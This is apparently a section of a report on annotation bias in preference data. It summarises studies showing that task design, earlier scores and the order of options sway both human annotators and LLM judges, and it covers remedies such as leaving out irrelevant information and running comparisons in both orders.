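Steering annotators is a remedy when they apply a policy on the developer's behalf and the developer has good reasons for it, but it is a bias when the developer presents the labels as evidence of what people prefer. A developer who wants both could steer most annotators, leave a random group unsteered and publish the difference between the two groups' labels. The unsteered group could also judge the finished model, to test whether the policy produced answers that people like.

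Other remedies steer annotators less openly. DxHF signals which claims matter by showing them in darker text, based on a relevance score that annotators didn't choose. An explicit question at least lets annotators and outside readers see the standard and object to it.

### Replacing people with AI judges

The way a developer presents a task affects the answers of AI judges too, even though they don't get tired or worry about pay. Reiter and colleagues had seven language models label the 3,000 tweets from the five-design experiment. They used 12 task designs, which varied whether the model judged the two qualities together, whether it saw tweets one at a time or in batches of six, and whether it had to state its confidence. Each model labelled every tweet three times under each design.

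Median agreement (kappa) was 0.91 when a model repeated the same design and 0.76 when the design changed. The design change probably caused most of the drop, because the second figure compares each model's most common label from three runs, which removes some random variation. A developer who only repeated one design would have thought the labels very reliable. Agreement with the majority of human annotators was 0.54.

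Across all combinations of model and design, the share of tweets labelled as hate speech ranged from 14.5% to 53.0%. Much of that range comes from the choice of model. For a fairer comparison with people, the researchers left out the designs that asked for confidence. Across the remaining designs, the standard deviation for the AI judges was 4.6 percentage points for offensive language and 5.1 for hate speech, against 3.3 and 2.7 for people. This suggests that the AI judges were more sensitive to design, but does not prove it, because the human and AI designs were not identical.

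Testing a design on people does not predict how it will affect a model that labels data. Asking about hate speech and offensive language together led people to label fewer tweets as offensive but led models to label more. Batching raised hate speech labels in three models and lowered them in four. Asking for confidence did not solve the problem either, because it raised offensive-language labels by 2.3 points.

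Earlier scores can influence AI judges much as suggested labels influence people. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to score 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, making 192,000 attempts in total. In one condition, they told the models that the text was a revision and gave a previous score, drawn at random from values below the pass mark of 4.

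Seven of the eight models gave lower scores in this condition. GPT-4.1's average fell by 0.41 points and Claude 4.5 Sonnet's by 0.71, which cut the share of texts Claude passed by 22 percentage points. The prompt also mentioned the number of attempts, so the earlier score may not explain the whole effect. The experiment can't show whether a high earlier score would raise ratings, because all the earlier scores were below 4.

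On one summarisation task with GPT-4.1, the researchers tried a warning to ignore the extra information, but it did not reduce the effect. Seeing an earlier score lowered the average score by 0.46 points with the warning and 0.43 without it. The average after seeing an earlier score was higher with the warning (4.04 versus 3.82), but the warning also raised scores when there was no earlier score to ignore. Asking the model to reason step by step increased the drop to 0.63 points.

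The same warning worked better when GPT-4.1 sorted business messages into three categories. On messages that an earlier system had classified correctly, showing a wrong label cut GPT-4.1's accuracy from 76.3% to 68.5%. With the warning, accuracy was 74.4% whether or not it saw the wrong label. Kapetanovic and colleagues conclude that the direct safeguard is to leave out irrelevant information. Developers can often do this without any drawback, and it is like hiding suggestions from a human annotator.

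Position can affect AI judges even more. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four models compare summaries of 200 science articles. They kept the summaries close to a fixed length because, without this control, the longer one had won 74% of decided comparisons. When the judges had to pick a winner, swapping the order changed the preferred summary in 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the judge and the layout.

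The judges usually favoured whichever summary was next to the article in the prompt. With the article first, DeepSeek-V3.1 picked whichever summary was shown first in both orders for 52% of pairs, and whichever was shown second in both orders for 1%. By the formula for flipped duplicates, a bias that strong would turn an even split into 88–12. With the article last, the same model favoured the second summary.

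Zarei and colleagues tested two remedies, an "Equal" option and a step in which the judge first writes an analysis of the summaries. They used a version of the task in which the judge assessed four qualities separately, such as coherence and informativeness. Using both remedies cut disagreement between the two orders by 44% to 65%, but using either one alone sometimes increased it.

That reduction looks less impressive next to the simpler task of picking the better summary overall. These are the rates of disagreement with the article first:

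| Judge | Overall choice, no remedies | Separate qualities, no remedies | Separate qualities, both remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 28.0% | 73.8% | 36.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 27.1% | 40.3% | 18.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 25.2% | 32.8% | 11.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 53.2% | 40.3% | 18.1% |

Judging the qualities separately had increased disagreement for three of the four models, and the remedies partly reversed that increase. Even with the remedies, GPT-4o-mini was less consistent than when it only picked a winner.

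Much of the remaining consistency came from ties. With both remedies, the judges answered "Equal" in both orders for 51% to 67% of comparisons and picked the same winner in both for only 9% to 29%. Calling near-identical summaries equal may be right, but a developer who needs preference data would have few pairs left to train on. The study used no human judgements, so it is unclear whether the more consistent verdicts are closer to what people prefer.

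A simpler safeguard is to run every comparison in both orders and discard those where the two verdicts conflict. This doubles the number of AI judgements, which is affordable when each costs less than a cent, but it can't remove a bias towards length or style. None of the three studies used the strongest models available in late 2026, so current judges may be more consistent. A developer can check this by running the chosen judge on the same items with several prompts and in both orders, and by comparing a sample of its verdicts with verdicts from people who haven't seen the judge's.
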